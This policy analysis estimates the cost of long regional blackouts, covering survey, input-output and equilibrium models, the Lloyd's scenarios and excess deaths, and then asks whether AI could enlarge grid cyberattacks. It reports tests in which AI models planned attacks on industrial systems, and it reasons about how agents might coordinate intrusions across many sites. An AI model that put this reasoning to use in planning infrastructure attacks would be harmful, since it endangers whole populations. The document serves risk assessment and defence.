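For small businesses, multiplying the one-day cost by 14 gives four times the two-week cost that owners reported, because much of their loss comes early, when equipment is damaged and materials spoil. For households and large customers, multiplication works fairly well at two weeks but underestimates the cost at 30 days, when backup supplies and other ways of coping have begun to fail.

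The longer outages in the questions also covered larger areas. The one-day outage affected a single neighbourhood, the 14-day outage a region and the 30-day outage the whole island, so the answers combine the effects of duration and area. Only 19 large companies gave usable answers.

Baik and colleagues estimated that an island-wide blackout would cost $1 billion after one day, $5 billion after 14 and $29 billion after 30. The total grows almost sixfold between day 14 and day 30, although no group's median cost more than triples. They fitted business costs with a formula that grows exponentially, which probably explains much of the difference. Still, their results are evidence against using a flat daily rate, such as the $214 per person that FEMA, the federal disaster agency, applies to outages of any length.

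### Tracing losses from one industry to another

Input-output models describe what industries buy from each other with a table, A, in which each entry aᵢⱼ is the value of product i that industry j needs to make a dollar's worth of its own product. If x lists the output of every industry and f lists what final customers buy, then

x = Ax + f, so x = (I − A)⁻¹ f

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1.

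Suppose an invented town has a power company that produces $100 million of electricity a week and factories that produce $500 million of goods. Each dollar of electricity requires 20 cents of goods, and each dollar of goods requires 10 cents of electricity. The factories therefore buy half the electricity and households buy the other half. If an outage cuts household purchases of electricity by $10 million, the model gives

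- power company: 10 / (1 − 0.1 × 0.2) = $10.2 million of lost output
- factories: 0.2 × 10.2 = $2.0 million of lost output.

The $12.2 million total counts only the goods that the power company no longer buys, and leaves out what factories can't make because their machines have stopped. At the other extreme, a "critical input" model assumes that because households have lost 20% of their electricity, every industry loses 20% of its output, which comes to $120 million.

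An inoperability model expresses losses as a share of normal output. For the same drop in household purchases, the power company is 10.2% inoperable and the factories 0.4%, which are the same dollar losses written as percentages. The method is more informative when analysts estimate the percentages from evidence, as Anderson and colleagues did for the 2003 blackout in North America. They used inoperability of 26% on the first day, 20% on the second and 7% on the third, and estimated a loss of up to $6.53 billion.

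*Assessing the Sensitivities of Input–Output Methods* (Sprintson and Oughton, 2026), which cites that estimate, applies all three kinds of model to real outages. Its estimates of the US loss from the 2021 Texas blackout range from $0.1 billion to $13 billion. Even within one model, the result varies about threefold depending on whether the outage is measured by households cut off, electricity lost or the dimming of night-time lights in satellite images.

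### Allowing people to adapt

In a basic input-output model, firms don't switch suppliers or work overtime after the power returns. A general equilibrium model lets prices and purchases change until supply matches demand in every market, so customers can buy elsewhere and workers can move to firms that still have power. Its weakness is that modellers have to assume how readily customers and workers would make these changes.

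In *Estimating the Economic Impacts of Widespread, Long-Duration Power Interruptions*, Larsen, Baik and colleagues (2023) reduced that guesswork by surveying customers of Commonwealth Edison (ComEd), the utility that serves the Chicago area. They used the answers to set up an equilibrium model of the region, which compares three months that include a blackout with three normal months. The table uses figures that Berkeley Lab published later. For comparison, the last column shows the cost of a complete halt in output for the length of the outage.

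| Outage across ComEd's area | GDP lost | Share of three months' GDP | Share if all output stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $1.8 billion | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| 3 days | $3.7 billion | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| 14 days | $15.2 billion | 10.4% | 15.4% |

A one-day blackout costs slightly more than a day's output, probably because some disruption continues after the power returns. A two-week blackout costs only about two-thirds of two weeks' output. Most households said they would move somewhere else for a while, and many businesses said they would rent generators or transfer work to other sites. Restaurants and hotels gain business in the model. When only some counties lose power, others can gain too.

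These results may not apply to a much larger blackout. The survey described an outage within 20 miles of the respondent, with the utility announcing within hours how long it would last. In a blackout across 15 states, people would have to travel much farther to find power, and engineers searching for malware might be unable to say when power would return. Larsen and colleagues also warned that rental generators might run short.

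| Method | Backup power | Substitution | Catch-up | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of lost load from surveys | Counts if respondents allow for it | Only what respondents plan themselves | Counts if the survey asks about it | Mostly tested for outages of hours |
| Input-output | Ignored unless the analyst shrinks the initial loss | None | None | Loss grows in proportion |
| Inoperability | Can lower the assumed percentages | None in the basic version | None in the basic version | Analyst can set a percentage for each day |
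| General equilibrium | Can be built in from surveys | Central to the method | Partly, within the period modelled | Analyst runs each length separately |

### How Lloyd's reached $243 billion

Lloyd's *Business Blackout* uses two of these approaches. It estimates direct losses by multiplying the electricity each sector would go without by that sector's value of lost load, taken from a survey of 267 business sites in Austria. In S1, the mildest version of the scenario, wholesale and retail trade goes without 387 million kWh at $37.08 per kWh, a loss of about $14.4 billion. Direct losses across all sectors total $60.9 billion.

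Lloyd's applied the Austrian values for a 48-hour outage to blackouts that last for weeks. It called this a worst case because the value per kWh falls as an outage gets longer. For trade, it falls from $80.98 after four hours to $37.08 after 48. But the household value rises from $1.70 to $2.21, and the Puerto Rican answers suggest that some costs start to rise faster again after two weeks. The values for single industries are also uncertain. Lloyd's used $3.14 for manufacturing, although its main report cites studies that put the value for industrial customers at $10 to $50.

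Direct losses come to $16.1 billion for each average day without power in all three versions, because they use the same values. The region's entire economic output in 2013 was only $13.6 billion a day. Direct losses can exceed output, since they include household losses and may count sales rather than value added, but a figure this high allows little for backup power or for production made up later.

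The five-year losses come from a separate calculation with a model of the whole economy by the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, not from adding an allowance for knock-on effects to the direct losses. Lloyd's assumed that exports from the blackout area stop and that consumption and labour productivity there fall by half. The area has 29.5% of the US population, so in S1 the national fall in consumption over one quarter is 50% × 29.5% × 3.78 days / 91 days = 0.61%.

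| | S1 | S2 | X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in consumption and in labour productivity | 0.61% | 1.31% | 2.24% |
| Fall in exports | 1.32% | 2.84% | 4.85% |
| Fall in confidence | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Direct losses | $60.9 billion | $130.2 billion | $222.8 billion |
| Five-year GDP loss | $243 billion | $544 billion | $1,024 billion |
| Five-year loss divided by direct losses | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Five-year loss, in days of the region's total output | 18 | 40 | 75 |

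In S1, the five-year loss equals 18 days of the region's output, although the average customer is without power for less than four days. Halving the region's output for four days would cost about $26 billion. Nearly 90% of the loss must therefore come from effects outside the region and from the slow recovery, which takes almost three years in the model.

The assumed fall in confidence, which is 5%, 10% or 20% depending on the version, may account for much of this. It doubles from each version to the next, while the average outage grows by factors of 2.1 and 1.7. Lloyd's gave no calculation for these percentages and published no results that leave out the fall in confidence, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $243 billion depends on it. *A Risk Assessment Framework for the Socioeconomic Impacts of Electricity Transmission Infrastructure*, a study of solar storms in the United Kingdom,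 used the same model but reduced only household consumption and counted only one year of lost GDP.

A long regional blackout after an attack could well frighten investors and consumers more than one after a storm. But the blackouts in Spain, Texas and the north-eastern United States include no case in which lost confidence cost several times as much as the blackout itself.

### Cost per person-day

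Dividing each cost estimate by the person-days without power makes the estimates easier to compare. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, estimates that a blackout would have to affect around 100 million people for about a week to cause $100 billion of damage. For the 2003 blackout, the table uses 50 million people, the average outage of about 15 hours implied by the undelivered electricity, and a cost between Anderson's $6.53 billion and $10 billion. ComEd has over four million customers, or 8 to 12 million people at two or three people per customer.

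| Estimate | Cost | Person-days | Cost per person-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's S1, direct losses | $60.9 billion | 350 million | $173 |
| Lloyd's S1, five-year GDP | $243 billion | 350 million | $690 |
| Lloyd's S2, five-year GDP | $544 billion | 750 million | $720 |
| Lloyd's X1, five-year GDP | $1,024 billion | 1.29 billion | $800 |
| GovAI | $100 billion | 700 million | $140 |
| 2003 blackout | $6.5–10 billion | 31 million | $210–320 |
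| Chicago area, 1 day | $1.8 billion | 8–12 million | $150–225 |
| Chicago area, 14 days | $15.2 billion | 112–168 million | $90–135 |
| Puerto Rico, 1 day | $1 billion | 3.1 million | $322 |
| Puerto Rico, 14 days | $5 billion | 43 million | about $115 |
| Puerto Rico, 30 days | $29 billion | 93 million | about $310 |

These figures use prices from different years. In today's prices, the 2003 costs would be roughly 70% higher, which widens the gap between that short blackout and the two-week estimates. One-time costs such as spoiled stock make up a larger share of the cost of a short outage. GovAI's rate is close to the two-week figure for Chicago, which takes into account how people adapt.

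The Lloyd's five-year figures are much higher mainly because they include years of aftermath. The Lloyd's estimate of direct losses, $173, is within the range of the other estimates. Analysts can also get high totals when they apply surveys of short outages to a whole state. Berkeley Lab says its calculator puts the cost of a 24-hour blackout of all of Texas at "tens of billions of dollars", which is more than $600 per person even if the total is only $20 billion.

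The choice of rate changes how large an attack must be to cause a given loss. To cause a $100 billion loss, an attack would have to cut power for a week to 100 million people at GovAI's rate, or about 20 million at the rate for S1. For outages of up to two weeks, $100 to $300 per person-day is better supported than $700 because it is based on a real blackout and on surveys of how customers would respond. A much wider blackout could cost more than that range if people had nowhere to go for power or supplies.

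None of these rates gives a usable cost estimate for an 18-month national blackout. Such a blackout would amount to 175 billion person-days, and applying the X1 rate to that gives $140 trillion, several times what the US economy would normally produce in that time.

### Deaths and other harms

GDP is a poor measure of what people suffer in a blackout. A family stuck for a week in a hot flat without running water may lose no income, and the money it spends on bottled water and candles adds to GDP. Lloyd's described deaths in nursing homes, failed hospital generators and 10,000 people sickened by a chemical leak, but did not estimate how many people would die.

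In past blackouts, official counts have missed most of the deaths. Spain confirmed seven deaths after the blackout of April 2025. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) found 167 more deaths than expected for the time of year by the end of the second day after the blackout, with a 95% range of 28 to 300. Women over 84 accounted for most of the excess. A separate Spanish analysis, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, found 84 extra deaths on the first day after the blackout and 83 on the second.

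The excess in deaths was no longer clear over the full week. Some of those who died may have been so frail that they would have died within a few days anyway, or ordinary variation may have hidden the effect. Portugal had no clear excess.

The weather in Iberia was mild. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite a study that linked the August 2003 blackout to a 25% rise in non-accidental deaths and a doubling of accidental deaths. After a 2019 outage around Tokyo in hot weather, deaths rose by about 11% over three days, though *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* cautions that deaths may already have been rising in the affected districts.

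The main evidence on months-long outages comes from Hurricane Maria. *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure* reports that only 9 of Puerto Rico's 68 hospitals had power back after a month, and that dialysis centres appeared to lack generator fuel and clean water. The first official death toll was 64. A study for the government later raised it to 2,975, according to *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*. That figure includes deaths from flooding and other effects of the storm. *Energy, Poverty, and Health in Climate Change* cites a higher estimate of 4,645 deaths, and attributes 9.5% of them to a lack of electricity for breathing equipment.

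Mainland Spain's 167 deaths over about 18 million person-days without power come to about nine per million person-days. Puerto Rico's 2,975 deaths over roughly 310 million person-days come to almost ten. At that rate, a crude estimate is that about 3,300 people would die in S1 and 12,000 in X1. The true number could be far lower, because the low end of the Spanish range is 1.5 per million and the storm itself caused some of the deaths in Puerto Rico. It could also be higher, because the Lloyd's blackout happens in July and leaves some people without air conditioning for weeks. At an illustrative $10 million per death, 3,300 deaths would add $33 billion to the cost of S1, which is more than half its direct losses.

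A national total also doesn't show who bears the loss. In the Chicago study, high-income households lost relatively more in a one-day blackout, but after 14 days low-income households lost more, possibly because fewer of them could afford to leave.

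## Whether AI coordination across many sites would enlarge the worst case

No cyberattack has caused a blackout anywhere near as large as those in the cost estimates. AI could make one more likely by making attacks more frequent, by making more attackers capable of serious attacks, or by raising the ceiling, which is the largest outage that even the best attackers could cause.

Suppose government hackers can black out one city, and do so every ten years. If AI lets them do it every year, the expected damage per year rises tenfold, but the worst outage is still one city. It is also still one city if AI lets criminal gangs carry out the same attack. The worst case grows only if AI lets someone cause a larger outage than anyone could before, such as blacking out ten cities at once.

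More frequent attacks could still lead to a larger outage in practice. In the US blackout records that Clauset and colleagues studied, blackouts ten times as large were about one-twentieth as frequent. If outages from cyberattacks followed the same pattern, a tenfold increase in their number would make the largest one in a typical decade about six times as large. Cyberattacks have caused too few outages to show whether the pattern holds for them.

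### Where AI could make a difference

| Link in the estimate | What AI could change | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sites reached | How many networks one team can enter and keep track of | Equipment with no network connection |
| Equipment lost | How fast attackers learn unfamiliar equipment | Protective devices that have no software |
| Spread | How well attackers choose their targets and timing | How power divides among lines; the gaps between interconnections |
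| Restoration | Whether attackers can keep disrupting a restart; how fast defenders can check control systems | Fuel, crews, transformer factories |
| Cost | Very little directly | Heat, cold and the need for water and medical care |

AI would probably make the most difference to the first link, because getting into a network is mostly software work. The later links depend more on physical things.

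### What a $100 billion attack would require

Matthew van der Merwe examined the question in a July 2026 report for GovAI's *Threat Modeling* series. The report describes a blackout in which around 100 million people lose power for roughly a week. This would be "four orders of magnitude" (about 10,000 times) more disruptive than any cyberattack on a grid so far.

That comparison holds up against the largest known case, the 2015 attack in Ukraine. The $100 billion blackout comes to 700 million person-days, and the Ukrainian total depends on how many people each customer represents and how long they were without power:

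| People cut off in Ukraine | Average outage | Person-days | Size of the $100 billion blackout by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450,000 | 1 hour | 19,000 | 37,000 times as large |
| 560,000 | 3 hours | 70,000 | 10,000 times as large |
| 675,000 | 6 hours | 169,000 | 4,100 times as large |

The blackout would affect 150 to 220 times as many people as the one in Ukraine and last 28 to 168 times as long. Reaching more sites would mainly help attackers cut power to more people, not keep it off for longer.

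GovAI considered two ways attackers could cause such a blackout. They could physically damage critical equipment, or they could start a cascade and then prevent recovery. The main limit appeared to be coordination, because attackers would have to combine many different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets. GovAI found no single narrow technical obstacle on either route.

Attackers in Ukraine and Poland have already hit dozens of sites within a day, so the number of targets can't be the only difficulty. But blacking out 100 million people for a week would require hitting more important sites, run by more companies with different equipment.

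GovAI judged attacks causing $10 billion of damage to be qualitatively easier. The 2003 blackout cost up to that much, so one reason may be that attackers would only have to start a cascade, without prolonging the blackout afterwards.

GovAI wrote the report to help decide when AI companies should adopt costly safeguards. It concluded that the $100 billion scenario was a poor trigger for safeguards designed specifically against it. An AI system that let low-skilled attackers cause that much damage would probably create more serious dangers in other fields. The most capable states may already be able to mount such an attack, but fear of retaliation or escalation seems to restrain them outside active conflict.

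AI could weaken that restraint. Both *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argue that AI could make attacks harder to trace. For now, few groups could attack hundreds of sites, so investigators would have a short list of suspects. That list would grow if AI gave more groups the ability.

GovAI's John Halstead gave a broader reason for calm in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, saying that the damage from cyberattacks so far "just doesn't seem all that big". Like Johansmeyer's record of past attacks, this is weak evidence about a kind of attack nobody has yet tried.

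### A model of the expected loss

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated how AI changes the risk in nine scenarios. For each one, they calculated

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

If AI doubled all four factors, the expected loss would rise sixteenfold, but the damage from a single attack would only double. Expected loss can therefore rise a lot without the worst case becoming much larger.

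In one scenario, state-backed attackers target a US utility with 7 to 9 million customers and switch off about 30 busy substations in three grid regions. About a million customers lose power, and the grid loses 3,000 to 5,000 MW of demand. The number of customers affected is more than four times that in Ukraine in 2015, but the lost demand is at most 8% of that in the 2003 blackout.

The outage is this size partly because Murray and colleagues assumed that the attackers would hold back, aiming to cause billions of dollars in direct losses without making retaliation certain. At $100 to $300 per person-day, cutting off 2 to 3 million people for a full day would cost $0.2 billion to $0.9 billion. Reaching billions would require an outage lasting days, although Ukrainian crews restored power within hours after a similar attack.

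To estimate the effect of AI, the team considered two levels of capability. The first matched the best models of October 2025, which could complete about half the tasks in one hacking test and an eighth of those in another. The second was that of a hypothetical model that could complete them all. Expected losses rose at the first level in seven of the nine scenarios, including the large-utility one, and were significantly higher still at the second.

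The estimates for the large utility rested on the reasoning that the 2025 models could not yet help meaningfully with sophisticated intrusions, but that the hypothetical model probably could. With more capable AI, the estimated number of groups attacking large infrastructure grew relative to the number attacking small infrastructure, but successful attacks increased less against large targets than against small ones. This suggests that AI would lead more attackers to try large utilities without making them equally likely to succeed.

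These estimates came from a language model playing five experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. In a ransomware scenario that nine human experts also assessed, the simulated experts gave similar probabilities but often far fewer attackers and attacks. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as high. The infrastructure estimates may therefore be too low, but they could also be too high because they leave out how defenders would respond.

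Murray and colleagues advised against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their model is also poorly suited to estimating the worst case, because it treats the attack as a single success or failure and can't show what would happen if attackers reached 15 substations or 300. The team noted that rare, catastrophic outcomes would need separate modelling.

### Can agents replace a large team?

The idea that a shortage of skilled people limits hacking is older than today's AI systems. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) called cybersecurity "largely labor-constrained" and therefore well suited to automation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that AI removes the need for teams of experts and could let attackers target thousands of systems at once. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that AI programs will coordinate attacks on several targets, and says individuals could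 cause disruption that once required a government.

Attackers don't have to enter every site on the same day, but they do need access to all of them when they strike. The number they can use at once is roughly

sites held = new sites entered per year × average years of access

Suppose a team gets into four large, well-defended sites a year and keeps access to each for two years. It then has access to eight at a time, one fewer than the attackers destroy in the FERC scenario. If AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, let the team enter 40 sites a year, it has access to 80 at a time. But if AI also helps defenders find intruders within three months, the team has access to only ten.

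Faster intrusion could make an attack ten times larger or barely change its size, depending on how long intruders keep their access. Some have kept access to American infrastructure networks for at least five years.

Agents also speed up only the work they take over. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at each site, a team of the same size can handle at most ten times as many sites, however fast its agents are.

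The variety of the sites may be the strongest protection. Lloyd's and the National Academies both expected it to limit how far one method of attack could spread. The Washington Free Beacon opinion piece *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy* says the grid's distributed sites have given Americans some extra protection but warns that this advantage may soon end.

Differences between sites protect a grid partly because attackers have to study each system. If AI agents can read the technical documents and adapt a plan to each site, that study will take little effort. But attackers still wouldn't be able to bypass a mechanical safety device this way, or know whether a plan will work on equipment they have never tested.

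### The odds at many sites

Suppose an attack must disable 30 sites. The table compares a team that can attempt only 30 sites with one that can attempt 100 and needs any 30 of those attempts to succeed. In the last column, every site has the same flaw, so all the attempts succeed or fail together.

| Chance at each site | All 30 of 30, independent | At least 30 of 100, independent | Enough sites, if all share one flaw |
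|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost none | Almost none | 10% |
| 20% | Almost none | 1% | 20% |
| 30% | Almost none | 54% | 30% |
| 50% | 1 in a billion | Over 99.9% | 50% |
| 90% | 4% | Nearly certain | 90% |
| 99% | 74% | Nearly certain | 99% |

If an attack must succeed at 30 sites, a team that can attempt only 30 needs almost perfect methods. A team that can attempt 100 has a 1% chance of reaching 30 if each attempt has a 20% chance of success, and a better than even chance if each has a 30% chance. AI agents could therefore increase the risk more by allowing more attempts than by making each attempt more skilled.

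The 100-site column overstates the damage attackers could do in one respect, because it treats any 30 sites as equally useful. In simulations by Hines and colleagues, removing an area's busiest points cut off far more demand than removing random ones. A team that can only attack the sites it happens to get into would therefore cause a much smaller blackout than one that can choose its targets.

Extra attempts also create more chances to get caught. If each intrusion has an independent 2% chance of exposing the whole operation, 30 intrusions carry a 45% risk of exposure and 100 carry an 87% risk. But a utility that discovers an intrusion protects the others only if it warns them and they act in time. The Council on Foreign Relations described efforts to share such information across the industry as "in their infancy". *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Washington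 think tank CSIS, found that the government's coordination needed improvement even in smaller incidents.

A shared flaw enlarges the worst case most when an attack has a low chance of succeeding at each site. If that chance is 10%, independent attacks on 100 sites disable about ten and almost never reach 30. If all the sites share a flaw and the attacks succeed or fail together, there is a 10% chance of losing all 100.

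Battery storage is a possible example, because a grid may have many similar units. New Energy World's *Attacks on UK battery storage are predicted to occur* (2026) reports an estimate by the security firm Centrii that compromising 29% of Britain's battery capacity could cause a blackout affecting 67 million people, almost the whole population. Centrii put the direct cost at £2 billion to £10 billion, or about £30 to £150 per person, which suggests that the blackout, though nationwide, would last a day or two at most. Centrii may benefit commercially from high estimates, and the risk would depend heavily on how many of the batteries share a weakness.

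### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

By late 2026, attackers were using AI to break into many organisations. In August, US agencies warned of an "active threat" to the industrial controllers that run equipment such as pumps. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers were using AI-written scripts to scout for targets and develop their capabilities. The agencies warned that attacks on poorly protected controllers could disrupt industrial processes or damage equipment.

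An FBI notice of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), described faster and more automated attacks, including campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. AI tools helped with several stages of the attacks, from finding weaknesses to copying data. The notice describes intrusions and theft, not power cuts. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reported that CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some of them at infrastructure organisations.

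These campaigns are good evidence for more frequent attacks but weaker evidence for a larger worst case, because stealing data from many organisations is much easier than controlling their equipment at the same moment. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), people still chose the targets and supervised the tools. That work is part of what limits a team's size.

AI has also helped less skilled attackers. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack on devices with weak passwords. Large power plants should be harder to attack than those devices, but many small energy sites may not be.

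The security company Frenos tested something closer to an attack on a grid. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reported that Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps needed to reach particular goals. In 2,520 attempts at complete plans, the results varied widely:

- Three models succeeded about 90% of the time.
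- Three that Frenos considered to be at the frontier succeeded 17.9% to 31.9% of the time.
- The best foreign open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run, succeeded 36.2% of the time.
- The best American open-weight model succeeded 5.2% of the time.

Even the lower success rates could be useful to an attacker, who loses little when a plan fails. At a 36.2% success rate, ten independent attempts would produce at least one successful plan 99% of the time, though the attacker would still have to recognise it. Frenos also used a fairly simple setup, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thought a better one could have improved the results.

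The tests are directly relevant to GovAI's coordination limit because planning is part of the expert work needed to attack many sites. But the models were given the information about the targets and did not have to carry out the plans. The 90% success rate is for planning, not for disabling a substation. The tests also did not measure whether agents could keep dozens of intrusions hidden and ready to use at the same time.

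Clumsy attacks could also cause outages by accident. Sabin noted that industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected commands, so even a failed attack may disrupt it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that more attacks make an accidental catastrophe more likely. A grid that meets the N-1 rule should survive the loss of any one component, but the grid around San Diego did not meet that rule in September 2011.

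McDonnell (2026) reports in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* that the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid as of March 2026. A senior energy official told McDonnell that the grid's expansion was giving adversaries more to attack.

### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders are also using AI. Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) reports that the Energy Department uses it to find weaknesses in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* predicts that small and medium organisations, which lack money and experts and run much of the country's infrastructure, will benefit most. However, GAO lists cost and a shortage of AI skills among the obstacles to using these tools, and both are likely to hold back the same organisations.

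Fixing a weakness also takes longer than finding it. Operators may be unable to test or upgrade a control system without risking an interruption in service. An attacker with an AI tool doesn't have this constraint, so for a time both sides could know about a flaw while only the attacker can act quickly.

The speed of AI attacks also makes it hard to decide whether defences should act without human approval. The FBI recommends that organisations automatically isolate affected systems and let people review the decision afterwards. GAO's policy options include requiring human approval before an AI security tool takes any consequential action. Isolating the wrong computer is a nuisance in an office, but in a power plant it could take a generator offline, so a false alarm at many plants could cause some of the disruption an attacker wants.

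AI could help more after a blackout has begun. In the invented region with 60 power plants, where inspectors can check ten at a time and each check takes three days, restoring all demand takes 19 days. If AI let the same inspectors check 30 plants at a time, restoration would take seven days. An attack on many sites would then cause a much shorter blackout, even if it cut power to as many people.

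That benefit depends on keeping ways to run the grid without AI. Intruders now have to get past human operators to reach the equipment, and those operators can often take over when the computers fail, as crews did in Ukraine. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* warns that building AI into more critical systems could weaken both protections. Replacing many of those operators with similar AI systems would also give attackers a new flaw to exploit at many sites at once.
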